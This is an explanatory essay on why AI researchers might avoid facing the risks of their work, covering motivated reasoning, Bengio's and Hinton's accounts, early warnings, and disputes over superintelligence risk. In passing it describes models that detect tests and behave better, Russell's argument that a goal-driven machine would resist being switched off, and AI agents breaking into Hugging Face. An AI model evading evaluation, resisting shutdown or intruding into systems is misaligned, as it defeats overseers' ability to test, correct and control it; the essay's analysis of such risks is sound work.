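# Why AI researchers may avoid confronting the risks of their own work

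## What does it mean to avoid facing a risk?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous their work is. Some expect problems that ordinary engineering and regulation can handle. Others think the systems they are building could one day do harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, or worse. Some leading figures in the field explain part of this disagreement psychologically, saying that they themselves ignored or minimised the danger because facing it was painful. People who worry about AI have said the same of the profession as a whole. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, counted six speakers who held that researchers and institutions fall into motivated thinking, self-censorship or denial because the risks are unsettling.

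A scientist may read a careful argument that her line of research could end in disaster, look for an error, find none, and continue the research unchanged. Something close to this happened to Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known computer scientists in the field. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he understood the case for danger intellectually while "somehow looking the other way". An outsider who sees only that a scientist carried on cannot tell why. She may have avoided thinking about the danger, but she may also have had a good answer to the argument, or have accepted it fully and decided that the work was worth the danger.

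### Which risks, and why researchers' judgements matter

AI poses several kinds of risk. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for instance to run a fraud, break into a computer network or get help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. Other harms need no further progress in the technology, such as when a system that screens job applicants unfairly marks down some groups. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review commissioned by governments, lists loss of control under "malfunctions" and adds a class of systemic risks, which includes effects on jobs and human autonomy. It leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks that arise with the most capable systems.

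The most severe risks are called catastrophic or existential. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

A researcher can avoid facing any of these risks, including the modest ones, but the charge of avoidance is easier to check for some than for others. An engineer who ignores discrimination in a product already on sale could measure it this week. Nobody can measure what a machine more capable than its makers would do, and Bengio himself observes that there is no past experience from which to draw statistics. With so much data missing, assessments of that kind of danger have to rely on expert judgement.

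Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They wrote their review to help with this, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Its outside reviewers included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Most measures for managing the risks are still voluntary, so a great deal depends on what researchers inside those companies consider dangerous enough to test for, to delay or to report.

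The public cannot easily check AI researchers' estimates of risk. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter on doctors and medical researchers, points out that most people affected by a professional decision cannot judge whether it was sound, and that those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. If AI researchers' estimates were too low for reasons unconnected with the evidence, governments that relied on them would make the same error without knowing it.

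### Five states that look alike from outside

Lena, a hypothetical researcher, trains language models at a frontier lab. A colleague sends round a paper arguing that models like hers can recognise when they are being tested and behave better, so the tests could miss dangerous abilities. Lena carries on with her project and never mentions the paper in public. At least five states of mind could lead her to act this way.

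Lena may not know about the risk. The message got lost in a full inbox, and nobody in her training ever discussed this kind of failure. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) explain in *Information Avoidance* that such ignorance should not count as avoidance, because a person can hardly choose to avoid information that she doesn't know is available. The natural remedy is to tell her. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey, built partly on this idea, that asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with safety research and how exposure to different safety arguments shifted their views. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimated probability that AI leads to catastrophe.) If Lena is calm because she doesn't know about the risk, a good summary of the paper ought to worry her.

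She may instead have read the paper closely, rerun part of the analysis, and judged the risk low. She thinks the effect depends on an artificial set-up and that monitoring after release would catch what the tests missed. If she is wrong, she has made an ordinary scientific mistake, and a colleague could try to change her mind by showing her better data.

In a third version, Lena avoids the risk. Perhaps she read the first page, thought of the six years she had put into the project, and closed the file. Or she read to the end and accepted the first objection she thought of without asking whether it was any good. Both are avoidance, which here means failing to examine a risk, or judging it too leniently, because the conclusion would be unwelcome. Bardon (2020), in *The Truth About Denial*, distinguishes the two. He calls it compartmentalization when people keep an awkward fact out of mind without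 changing their beliefs, and "denial" when they change their picture of the facts until the awkwardness is gone. He thinks denial is harder to undo. A friend might persuade Lena to reopen a file she had closed, but if she has talked herself into a bad objection, she believes she has already dealt with the matter.

Suppose instead that Lena finds the paper convincing and tells her husband so, but keeps quiet at work because she needs the job. She has then faced the risk, at least in private, but she has not been candid at work. If she went on to assure a journalist that there was nothing to worry about, she would be lying.

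Finally, Lena may accept the risk and continue. Asked over dinner, she says that the danger is real, perhaps one in twenty, and that she stays because the medical benefits could be enormous or because she hopes to make the systems safer from inside. She is facing the risk, though her choice may be reckless and many people would find her answer more disturbing than avoidance.

Real people don't fit neatly into these categories. Someone who stays silent about a risk for years can come to believe that it isn't serious. Someone who openly accepts a risk of one in twenty may have reached that figure through lenient reasoning, and would have quit if it had been one in five. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Information helps with ignorance, better arguments help with honest error, and legal protection for employees who speak out would help those who stay silent. It isn't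 clear that any of these would do much for someone who doesn't want to know.

Avoidance describes how somebody came to a belief, not whether the belief is true. Lena could close the file out of dread and the paper could still be wrong. Bardon's test for denial is stricter. A person is in denial when she has little reason to believe something, has met good reasons to doubt it, and believes it only because of some emotional need. His leading example is the rejection of climate science, where a clear scientific consensus shows what the evidence supports. There is no comparable consensus on extreme AI risk, so calling a sceptic "in denial" usually assumes the answer to the question in dispute. Many cases may be closer to what Bardon calls wishful thinking, a comfortable belief held without solid evidence either way.

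### Terms

In motivated reasoning, the wish for a conclusion affects how a person seeks and weighs evidence, usually without her noticing. Kunda (1990), in the classic paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. Their wish biases which memories and rules they call up while assembling it. Intelligent people with technical knowledge have no obvious immunity, since they can draw on more material to justify the conclusion they want.

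Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own conduct. Lena's belief that she does good in the world conflicts with her belief that her work may do great harm, and she can reduce the discomfort by changing her work or one of the beliefs.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has already spent and cannot recover. Lena's six years are gone whether or not she continues, so she should not base her next decision on them alone, although people often do.

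Information avoidance is choosing not to learn something available and useful because knowing it would hurt, as when a patient declines a free test for a treatable disease. The simplest method is not to look, but Golman and colleagues also include looking and then shifting attention elsewhere, conveniently forgetting, and declining to draw the obvious conclusion.

A person has a conflict of interest when their duty to judge impartially competes with a personal stake in the result. The stake can be money, but the National Academies also list professional advancement and recognition. They insist that calling something a conflict of interest describes the situation and is not an accusation. A conflict exists whether or not it affects anyone's judgement, so Lena has one from the day she accepts shares in the company.

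### What could separate avoidance from honest disagreement

Calling a belief motivated explains little by itself. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, in a text that Chris Mooney reposted in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, says that anyone who makes the charge must at least name the need that biased the person's thinking and the mechanism by which it did so. Otherwise the claim is circular, because the belief's usefulness to her is the only proof that she holds it for that reason. Kunda recounts that psychologists had the same problem in the 1970s, when critics could reinterpret all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning without any motive, because the flattering conclusions might have seemed more plausible to people given what they already believed. Four kinds of evidence can support the charge without this circularity, though each also has an innocent explanation.

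A person's own later account is the most direct evidence of avoidance. Only Lena knows that she closed the file with a sinking feeling. But she gives the account after she has changed her mind, and people who know an outcome tend to think they could have predicted it. Kunda lists this hindsight bias among the errors that can persist even when people have reason to be accurate. Also, if motivated reasoning mostly escapes notice, then Lena did not observe hers at the time. She is inferring it years later, as a biographer would, and she may find it easier to say that she looked away than that she looked and got it wrong. Such accounts are also a biased sample, because researchers who still think the risk is small have no reason to write them. A dated email or diary entry would be better evidence than a recollection.

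Another sign is a belief that changes with a person's interests while the evidence stays the same. Suppose Lena put the danger at one in ten as a student and one in a thousand a month after joining the lab, with no new findings in between. That change would be suspicious. A difference between lab employees and outsiders is much weaker evidence, because people who already think a technology is safe are more likely to work on it. Employees may also have seen test results that outsiders have not. Comparing the same person's estimates before and after her stake changed would rule out the first explanation but not the second.

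Avoidance can also show up as a higher standard of proof for unwelcome results. Lena accepts a single favourable test as grounds for releasing her model, but asks for three replications and a theory when a test of similar quality turns out badly. Yet extra scrutiny of surprising claims is often good practice. Someone with strong earlier evidence that a system is safe should want more than one odd result before changing her mind, and two people who start from different beliefs can read the same study differently without either being biased. *The Fake News Effect* (2020), which set out to identify motivated reasoning by experiment, describes distinguishing it from Bayesian updating (revising beliefs by the rules of probability) as a major challenge. A fair test is therefore how Lena treats an equally surprising result that she would welcome. If she accepts it without the extra checks, her prior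 beliefs no longer explain the difference.

A researcher may also fail to look at relevant information that is easy to get. Golman and colleagues count this as avoidance in the full sense only if she knows the information exists and would decline it even if getting it took no time, money or effort. The second condition is hard to establish, since getting almost any information takes at least some time. Lena has forty unread papers, and skipping one of them is normally just a way to manage her workload. Golman and colleagues add that people may use a real obstacle to excuse, even to themselves, a choice they made for other reasons, so "I was too busy" can be true without being the explanation. The evidence of avoidance would be stronger if a colleague offered to tell Lena over lunch how her own model did on the test, so that finding out took no extra time, and she said she would rather not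 hear. Even then, her motive might be calculation rather than dread, because an employee who knows of a bad result may have to report it.

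## What have Bengio and Hinton said about seeing the risks late?

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, in which large artificial neural networks are trained on data. They won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio and Hinton now warn that AI could threaten humanity's survival, an alarm LeCun does not share, and both say they should have worried sooner. Bengio says he couldn't face the thought, while Hinton says he believed the danger was decades away.

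### Bengio's account

Bengio, who started research in 1986, says that for most of his career he gave no thought to harmful uses of his work, because his results seemed far from human abilities and only academics cared about them. When industry took up deep learning in the 2010s, he began to think about its effects on society, mostly the good ones.

Bengio did take some harms seriously. He started the discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, worked on biases that lead to discrimination, and favoured a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Laws could deal with harms like these while AI research continued as before. The possibility of losing control of machines more capable than people was more awkward for him, because he was trying to close the gap between machine and human intelligence in his own research.

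He met that possibility in a preprint of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, co-author of a well-known AI textbook. Russell argued that such a loss of control could threaten humanity's existence. Bengio says he understood this but had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally for me and my own career". He went on feeling good about his work. He doesn't claim to have found a mistake in Russell's reasoning. What he had were some reassurances, which he says were common among AI researchers and still are:

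- Human-level AI was decades or even centuries away.
- The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that it was hard to feel threatened by them.
- Society would enjoy large benefits from AI well before anyone reached human level.
- Human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current systems, so it was hard to design safety measures for it yet.

He was also glad that somebody was studying AI safety, and content to continue his own work on giving neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

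Nearly all of these reassurances depend on the first, that human-level AI is far off. If it is a century away, the benefits will come first and today's methods may be obsolete by the time safety matters. Neither point offers much comfort if it is only ten years away. A change in that one forecast could therefore undo all of the reassurances, as Bengio says happened to him.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. He had published papers on what such systems lacked, so this was a natural test, though it might look like avoidance. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4, the next model, reasoned noticeably better, probably because of more computing power and more or better training rather than any new design principle. Bengio had also spent over two years on a method that might supply the reasoning these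 systems still lacked. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

His concern grew through the winter and spring of 2023. He signed an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more of the research on AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. By his own account, he read further into the safety research only after his forecast had changed, about four years after Russell's preprint had given him a reason to.

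### From "looking the other way" to "motivated reasoning"

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio denies having told anyone this. He had told the BBC that the subject was emotionally challenging for people who, like him, had built their careers and identities around doing good for society. That August he wrote an essay to explain himself. He had been changing his mind about whether his research fitted his values, and he suggested that such thoughts are painful, so people brush them aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. This might help explain why intelligent colleagues disagreed so strongly about the risk. He applied the idea to both sides and assumed that biases were still affecting his own thinking.

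By October 2026 Bengio was much less tentative. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers at the frontier labs published by the newsletter Transformer, he writes that he "minimized" his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work could do harm. He says he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He again mentions the belief that the danger was remote, but now as something he "used to tell" himself, along with the belief that other people would be sure to find a fix in time.

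In Bardon's terms, Bengio mostly described compartmentalization in 2023. His 2026 account is closer to denial, because he now says his wish to continue his work affected what he believed about the danger.

His two accounts also end differently. In the essay, he is content with his work before 2023 and changes his views slowly over several months. In the letter, he says "the cognitive dissonance became too much" when ChatGPT came out, and that he felt from then on that he had no choice. This implies that he already felt some dissonance, but it is hard to find in the earlier essay. Perhaps it was too faint for him to notice at the time, or perhaps he has simplified the story in the three years since.

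Bengio also wrote the letter to persuade its readers to leave their companies. He tells them that LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, and others like it need people like them. Because he hopes researchers will question their motives, he has an incentive to present his own past as a clear example. His diagnosis may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to give his more hesitant 2023 account at least equal weight.

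A month later he was milder again. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (November 2026), he said that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier and that "like most humans" he had concentrated on the good side of his work. He didn't mention motivated reasoning. A month is too short to suggest that he had changed his mind about his past. He was answering a general question for a general audience, and CBS had edited the interview for length.

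He had become more worried about the danger itself. He told CBS News that, after two developments in 2026, he expected things to go wrong sooner than he had before: the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's model Mythos, and the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In all three versions of his account, he says that he was absorbed in the promise of his research and gave too little thought to the harm it might do, though his explanation for this varies from inattention to self-deception.

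### Hinton's account

Hinton talked about the danger years before he left Google. At a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian heard him talking with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book on the risks of machines more intelligent than people. Khatchadourian reported in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) that Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself in "the camp that is hopeless". Hinton thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people.

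Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". People often repeat this remark together with Robert Oppenheimer's description of the atomic bomb as "technically sweet", but Khatchadourian made that comparison, and Hinton doesn't mention Oppenheimer in the reported exchange.

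Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological wiring, but less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

He seems to have been facing the risk rather than keeping it out of his mind. He could state the difficulty in a sentence or two, he expected governments to misuse the technology, and he gave curiosity as his real reason for going on. Of the states of mind that the fictional Lena might have been in, his seems closest to accepting a risk and continuing. Still, he was making conversation at the end of a conference, and accepting a danger that you place at least 55 years away is different from accepting one that is close.

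Hinton left Google in 2023, ten years after it bought his start-up for $44 million. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* (2023) quotes him as saying that he left so he could discuss the dangers without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. So he felt that his job restricted what he could say, though he didn't suggest that it had affected his thinking. He had also shared his doubts about control with a reporter in 2015, while he worked there.

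The same week, Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, quoted Hinton telling the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The word "console" suggests he knew the argument comforted him, although a comforting argument can also be true.

The headline on Prakash's article says that Hinton regretted his life's work, but The Verge's *Nobody wants to be another Oppenheimer* (2023), reporting the same interview, says only that part of him did. According to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), Hinton denied feeling any "guilty regret" when he was in Stockholm to collect the Nobel Prize in December 2024. He defined this as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't do, and said he would do the same again in the same circumstances.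 He did wish he had thought about safety earlier, because superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses even the most intelligent people, was coming faster than he had expected.

He explained the delay that same week. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), published by the Nobel Prize organisation, he said he had always thought that superintelligence was a long way off and that people could worry about it later. He added that most people don't think about that problem until it gets close. This explanation is also psychological, but much gentler than Bengio's. People can neglect a distant problem just because nearer ones take up their attention, even if they don't find it painful to think about.

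The 2015 conversation only partly fits this. Hinton called himself hopeless, which does not obviously suggest that he assumed someone would solve the problem later. Earlier at the same meeting, Bostrom had complained about people who thought control was probably hopeless and people who thought it would take care of itself, because both could conclude that there was no need to do anything now. Hinton may have remembered his inaction better than the outlook that led to it.

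More recently he has sounded sadder, without taking back his denial of guilt. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 he was not sure whether the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. A month later he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it made him "very sad" to have put his life into developing something so dangerous that people weren't taking seriously enough. The Indian Express' *'They will wipe us out'* (2026) covered the interview under a headline about a man who "now regrets his life's work", but the same article reports that he does not regret his role, thinks AI would have arrived without him, and would make the same decisions again in the same position.

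### New forecasts and old motives

Both men changed their forecasts at about the time they became alarmed.

| Speaker and date | Forecast at the time | His earlier forecast, as he recalled it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2015 | AI no sooner than 2070 | none given | The New Yorker |
| Hinton, March 2023 | General-purpose AI, perhaps in 20 years or less | 20 to 50 years | Prakash |
| Hinton, May 2023 | Sooner than he had thought; no figure | 30 to 50 years or longer, for AI smarter than people | Popular Science |
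| Bengio, August 2023 | Human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | Decades to centuries | Bengio |
| Hinton, December 2024 | A 50% chance of AI smarter than people in roughly 4 to 19 years | "A long way off" | *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* |

Anyone who revised a forecast this far would have good reason to worry more, whatever they felt about their work. This may explain most of Hinton's increased concern. In his Nobel interview he gave the same example of the baby and its mother, and drew the same lesson about control, as he had nine years earlier, but he now expected the problem within his students' working lives. He had also found a new reason for concern. The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes his 2023 conclusion that digital intelligence is very different from human intelligence. Copies of one model can share what each has learned, as if thousands of people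 all knew whatever any one of them found out.

New evidence does less to explain why Bengio didn't work on the risk in the years between Russell's preprint and ChatGPT. His range of "decades to centuries" included dates within his own grandchild's lifetime, and although a long wait is a reason to postpone work on a danger, it is not a reason to think the danger unreal. Someone in his position might at least have tried to find out whether Russell was wrong. But no scientist can investigate every serious argument, and leaving this one to specialists was an ordinary division of labour. Either avoidance or a lack of time would explain those years.

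The forecasts themselves may also have been too comforting. Khatchadourian mentions a poll by Bostrom in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, twenty years before the earliest date Hinton would consider. But Khatchadourian calls such surveys unscientific. Hinton also had a respectable reason to expect slow progress, since he had spent decades watching neural networks disappoint people. And a distant date wasn't entirely convenient, because researchers who want funding do better to promise results soon.

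The record supports Hinton's memory that he used to think AI was far away, but his memory of how far is less consistent. Within about two months in 2023, he recalled his former estimate first as 20 to 50 years and then as 30 to 50 years or more. In 2015, his estimate had been at least 55 years. He may have shortened it in between, and the questions weren't quite the same. But if a careful scientist's memory of a number can vary like this, his memory of a motive deserves even more caution.

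This matters more for Bengio, whose claim is about a motive. He is a good witness to the fact that he read the preprint, believed the reassurances and kept working, and he gains little by admitting it. But his statement that he believed the reassurances because he needed to is an interpretation he reached years later and has put more strongly over time.

Hinton's remark to Bostrom is the only explanation here that either man gave before he became alarmed. His reason was that he liked the work, not that he was afraid or felt his self-image was threatened. He still described the work in much the same way ten years later, when he told Zhao (2025) that his mission in life had always been to understand how the brain learns.

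## Why did earlier AI researchers say little about the dangers of success?

By the time Bengio opened Russell's preprint in 2019, scientists had been warning about intelligent machines for nearly seventy years, yet few people working in AI discussed the subject. Many may have avoided it because it was painful, as Bengio says he did. But they may instead have been embarrassed to talk about human-level machines, because AI researchers had spent decades promising them and failing to build them.

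### The early warnings

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the dangers of success in a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He said a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought people would feel greatly humbled even if that kept the machines subservient. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as calling this a new danger that "can give us anxiety".

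Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was more specific in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He concluded that machines could escape their makers' full control without being more intelligent overall, because they work too fast for anyone to follow. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. People who use such machines therefore need to be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A common reason for dismissing the danger, even then, was that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. Wiener thought this was refuted by programs that learned to play checkers, which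 could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, expected machines to improve themselves. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. He still wanted the machine built, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival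 depended on building it early.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried more about people giving up control to machines than about machines taking it. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should never hand certain decisions to computers, however capable the computers become, because those decisions call for human judgement and compassion.

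### Bostrom's charge

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that most AI pioneers never considered that their work might be dangerous. He found this astonishing even for a period that was not very careful about new technology.

The four authors above do little to refute Bostrom. Turing died in 1954, two years before the Dartmouth workshop at which AI became a named field. Wiener and Good were mathematicians who followed the field closely from outside it. Weizenbaum worked among AI researchers, but John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", counted him among the field's hostile critics. Wiener and Good also complained that people dismissed or ignored the danger, which is evidence from the time in Bostrom's favor.

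McCarthy and Marvin Minsky are a greater difficulty for him, because they helped organise the Dartmouth workshop and led the field for decades. In 1976, McCarthy told Minsky that one of Minsky's papers promised to discuss the problems AI might bring but only recounted the opinions of science-fiction writers. He objected that novelists had distorted the subject, since a good story needs a conflict between roughly equal opponents. He didn't deny that there would be dangers, but expected them to differ from the fictional ones. He thought that nobody should let a poorly understood program act where it could cause a disaster, and that programs could be made to obey and to explain the consequences of what they proposed.

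Eight years later, Minsky (1984) described the problem himself in an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. He wrote that when we let a program choose how to carry out our wishes, we may find out too late that it has misinterpreted them, and that we deceive ourselves when we think our wishes are clear. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to make themselves more powerful, because a small, careless design mistake could lead them to put "their goals ahead of ours".

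Two of the field's most important founders did think about the danger, so Bostrom's charge is wrong about them if it means that they never did. It is fairer if it means that they did little about it. Minsky put his clearest warning at the back of a novel, which supports Good's remark about science fiction. The idea had been familiar in science fiction for decades. A timeline by Muehlhauser (2012) includes Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots with orders to protect people from harm lobotomise anyone who resists.

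These texts also don't suggest that the two men found the subject too painful to think about. McCarthy had an answer to the danger, though it may have been too optimistic. Others accepted the risk. According to a historical summary on the forum LessWrong, the roboticist Hans Moravec thought that AI might threaten humanity's existence but that society should probably face this to deal with other threats. However, the views of a few famous authors don't show what most of their colleagues thought, and colleagues who wrote nothing on the subject left no record of their reasons.

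### The 2009 panel

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a group of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of their work. Eric Horvitz, then AAAI's president, chaired the panel with Bart Selman. In its published terms of reference, AAAI told the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes three teams, which looked at the near term, more speculative long-term outcomes, and law and ethics.

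*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), an interim report by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, records general scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable about them.

The panellists collectively judged the risk to be low after a year of discussion, so they can't be accused of refusing to consider it, though it is less clear how hard they looked. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman summed up the mood as favouring careful study without urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and panellists thought them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he added, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception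 was "starting to work (finally!)".

### Mars and the 2016 dispute

The list of participants in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* includes Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both became prominent sceptics. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" from what he and others were then building to dangerous machines. The following March he told a conference that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng admitted robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He was already concerned that they would take people's jobs.

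Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, tried to find out what experts thought. In March 2016 AAAI sent a survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. It contained a single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence (covering social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity) and asked when the fellows thought we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. Eighty fellows replied, or 41%:

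| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the figures in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

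In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same magazine, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni was counting him as unworried even though he was one of the best-known researchers worried about the risk. The same figures, they wrote, would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom himself suspected that experts were giving too little weight to late dates. He had asked about harm in his own poll of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. By Dafoe and Russell's account, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be on balance bad for humanity or an existential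 catastrophe.

They were right about the survey. Its third answer also grouped anyone who expected superintelligence in 2045 with anyone who expected it in 2500. But a quarter of the fellows answered "never", and anyone who believes this has a reason not to worry about superintelligence. We can't tell from the survey whether those fellows reached that belief by examining the evidence.

In a printed reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and said that time would tell.

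### Russell's list of denials

Russell thought his colleagues were making excuses. He collected their arguments in a chapter of *Human Compatible* and adapted it for a magazine as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). According to *Book Review*, a discussion of *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex, he put the worst ones under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". The main arguments in his article are these:

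| Argument | Whom Russell cites | His reply |
|---|---|---|
| Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over | Unnamed AI researchers | It hardly deserves a reply |
| We can always switch it off | Many AI researchers | A superintelligent machine would prevent this |
| Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing | Kevin Kelly of Wired | Chimpanzees may have the better short-term memory, and they still depend on our mercy |
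| Superhuman AI is probably impossible | A report from the One Hundred Year Study, which grew out of the 2009 panel | The report offers no evidence |
| It is too far off to worry about | Ng | Preparing may take a long time |
| People worry out of ignorance | Etzioni | Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky were not ignorant |
| Worriers forget the benefits | Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg | There will be no benefits if the risks get out of hand |
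| Our culture of safety will deal with it | The psychologist Steven Pinker | That culture consists of people pointing out risks |
| AI won't have destructive drives unless we build them in | LeCun and Pinker | Self-preservation helps with almost any goal |
| A program clever enough to subvert society would understand the harm it was doing | The roboticist Rodney Brooks | It could understand the harm without caring |

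Russell argues against relying on being able to switch the machine off. Engineers usually build AI by giving a machine a fixed objective and having it find the best way to achieve it. A sufficiently intelligent machine will foresee that somebody might switch it off. Since it can't achieve its objective once it is off, it has a reason to prevent this, whatever the objective is and even if it has no fear of dying. Russell compares the hope of simply switching it off to the hope of beating AlphaGo, a champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares.

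The comparison isn't perfect, because a Go player can't cut off the opponent's electricity. Russell's conclusion follows only if the machine has both a motive and a means to protect itself, and McCarthy's rule about withholding the power to act was meant to deny it the means. Wiener also doubted the off switch because operators may not realise in time that they should use it, even if the machine is passive. Russell thinks engineers could remove the motive by building machines that are uncertain what their users want. Such a machine would take an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was doing something wrong, and would allow it. *Book Review* notes that this approach still faced large practical hurdles. The off switch may work one day, but only if somebody does the safety research first, so it isn't a reason to skip that research.

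Ng's comparison with Mars implies that the danger is remote and that nobody is heading toward it. Russell answers the first point by saying that the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start. He answers the second by saying that people are not trying to move billions of settlers to Mars, but they are spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

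The asteroid comparison refutes the idea that a distant danger needs no attention. It is a weaker reply to Ng's 2015 remark that he saw no realistic path from current methods to dangerous ones. We know what an asteroid is and how it moves, but a researcher who expects future AI to work quite differently may not know what to prepare for. Bengio found the same thought reassuring before 2023. It is a respectable reason for not making safety one's main work, but a poor reason to discourage the few people who wanted to try. Russell closes his chapter by joking that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic.

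### Krueger's explanation

Russell suspects that AI researchers who claim superhuman AI is impossible do so mainly out of tribalism. They feel that outsiders are attacking AI, so they defend it, even if that means saying their field will never reach its goal. He compares them to cancer biologists announcing that they have always known there would never be a cure.

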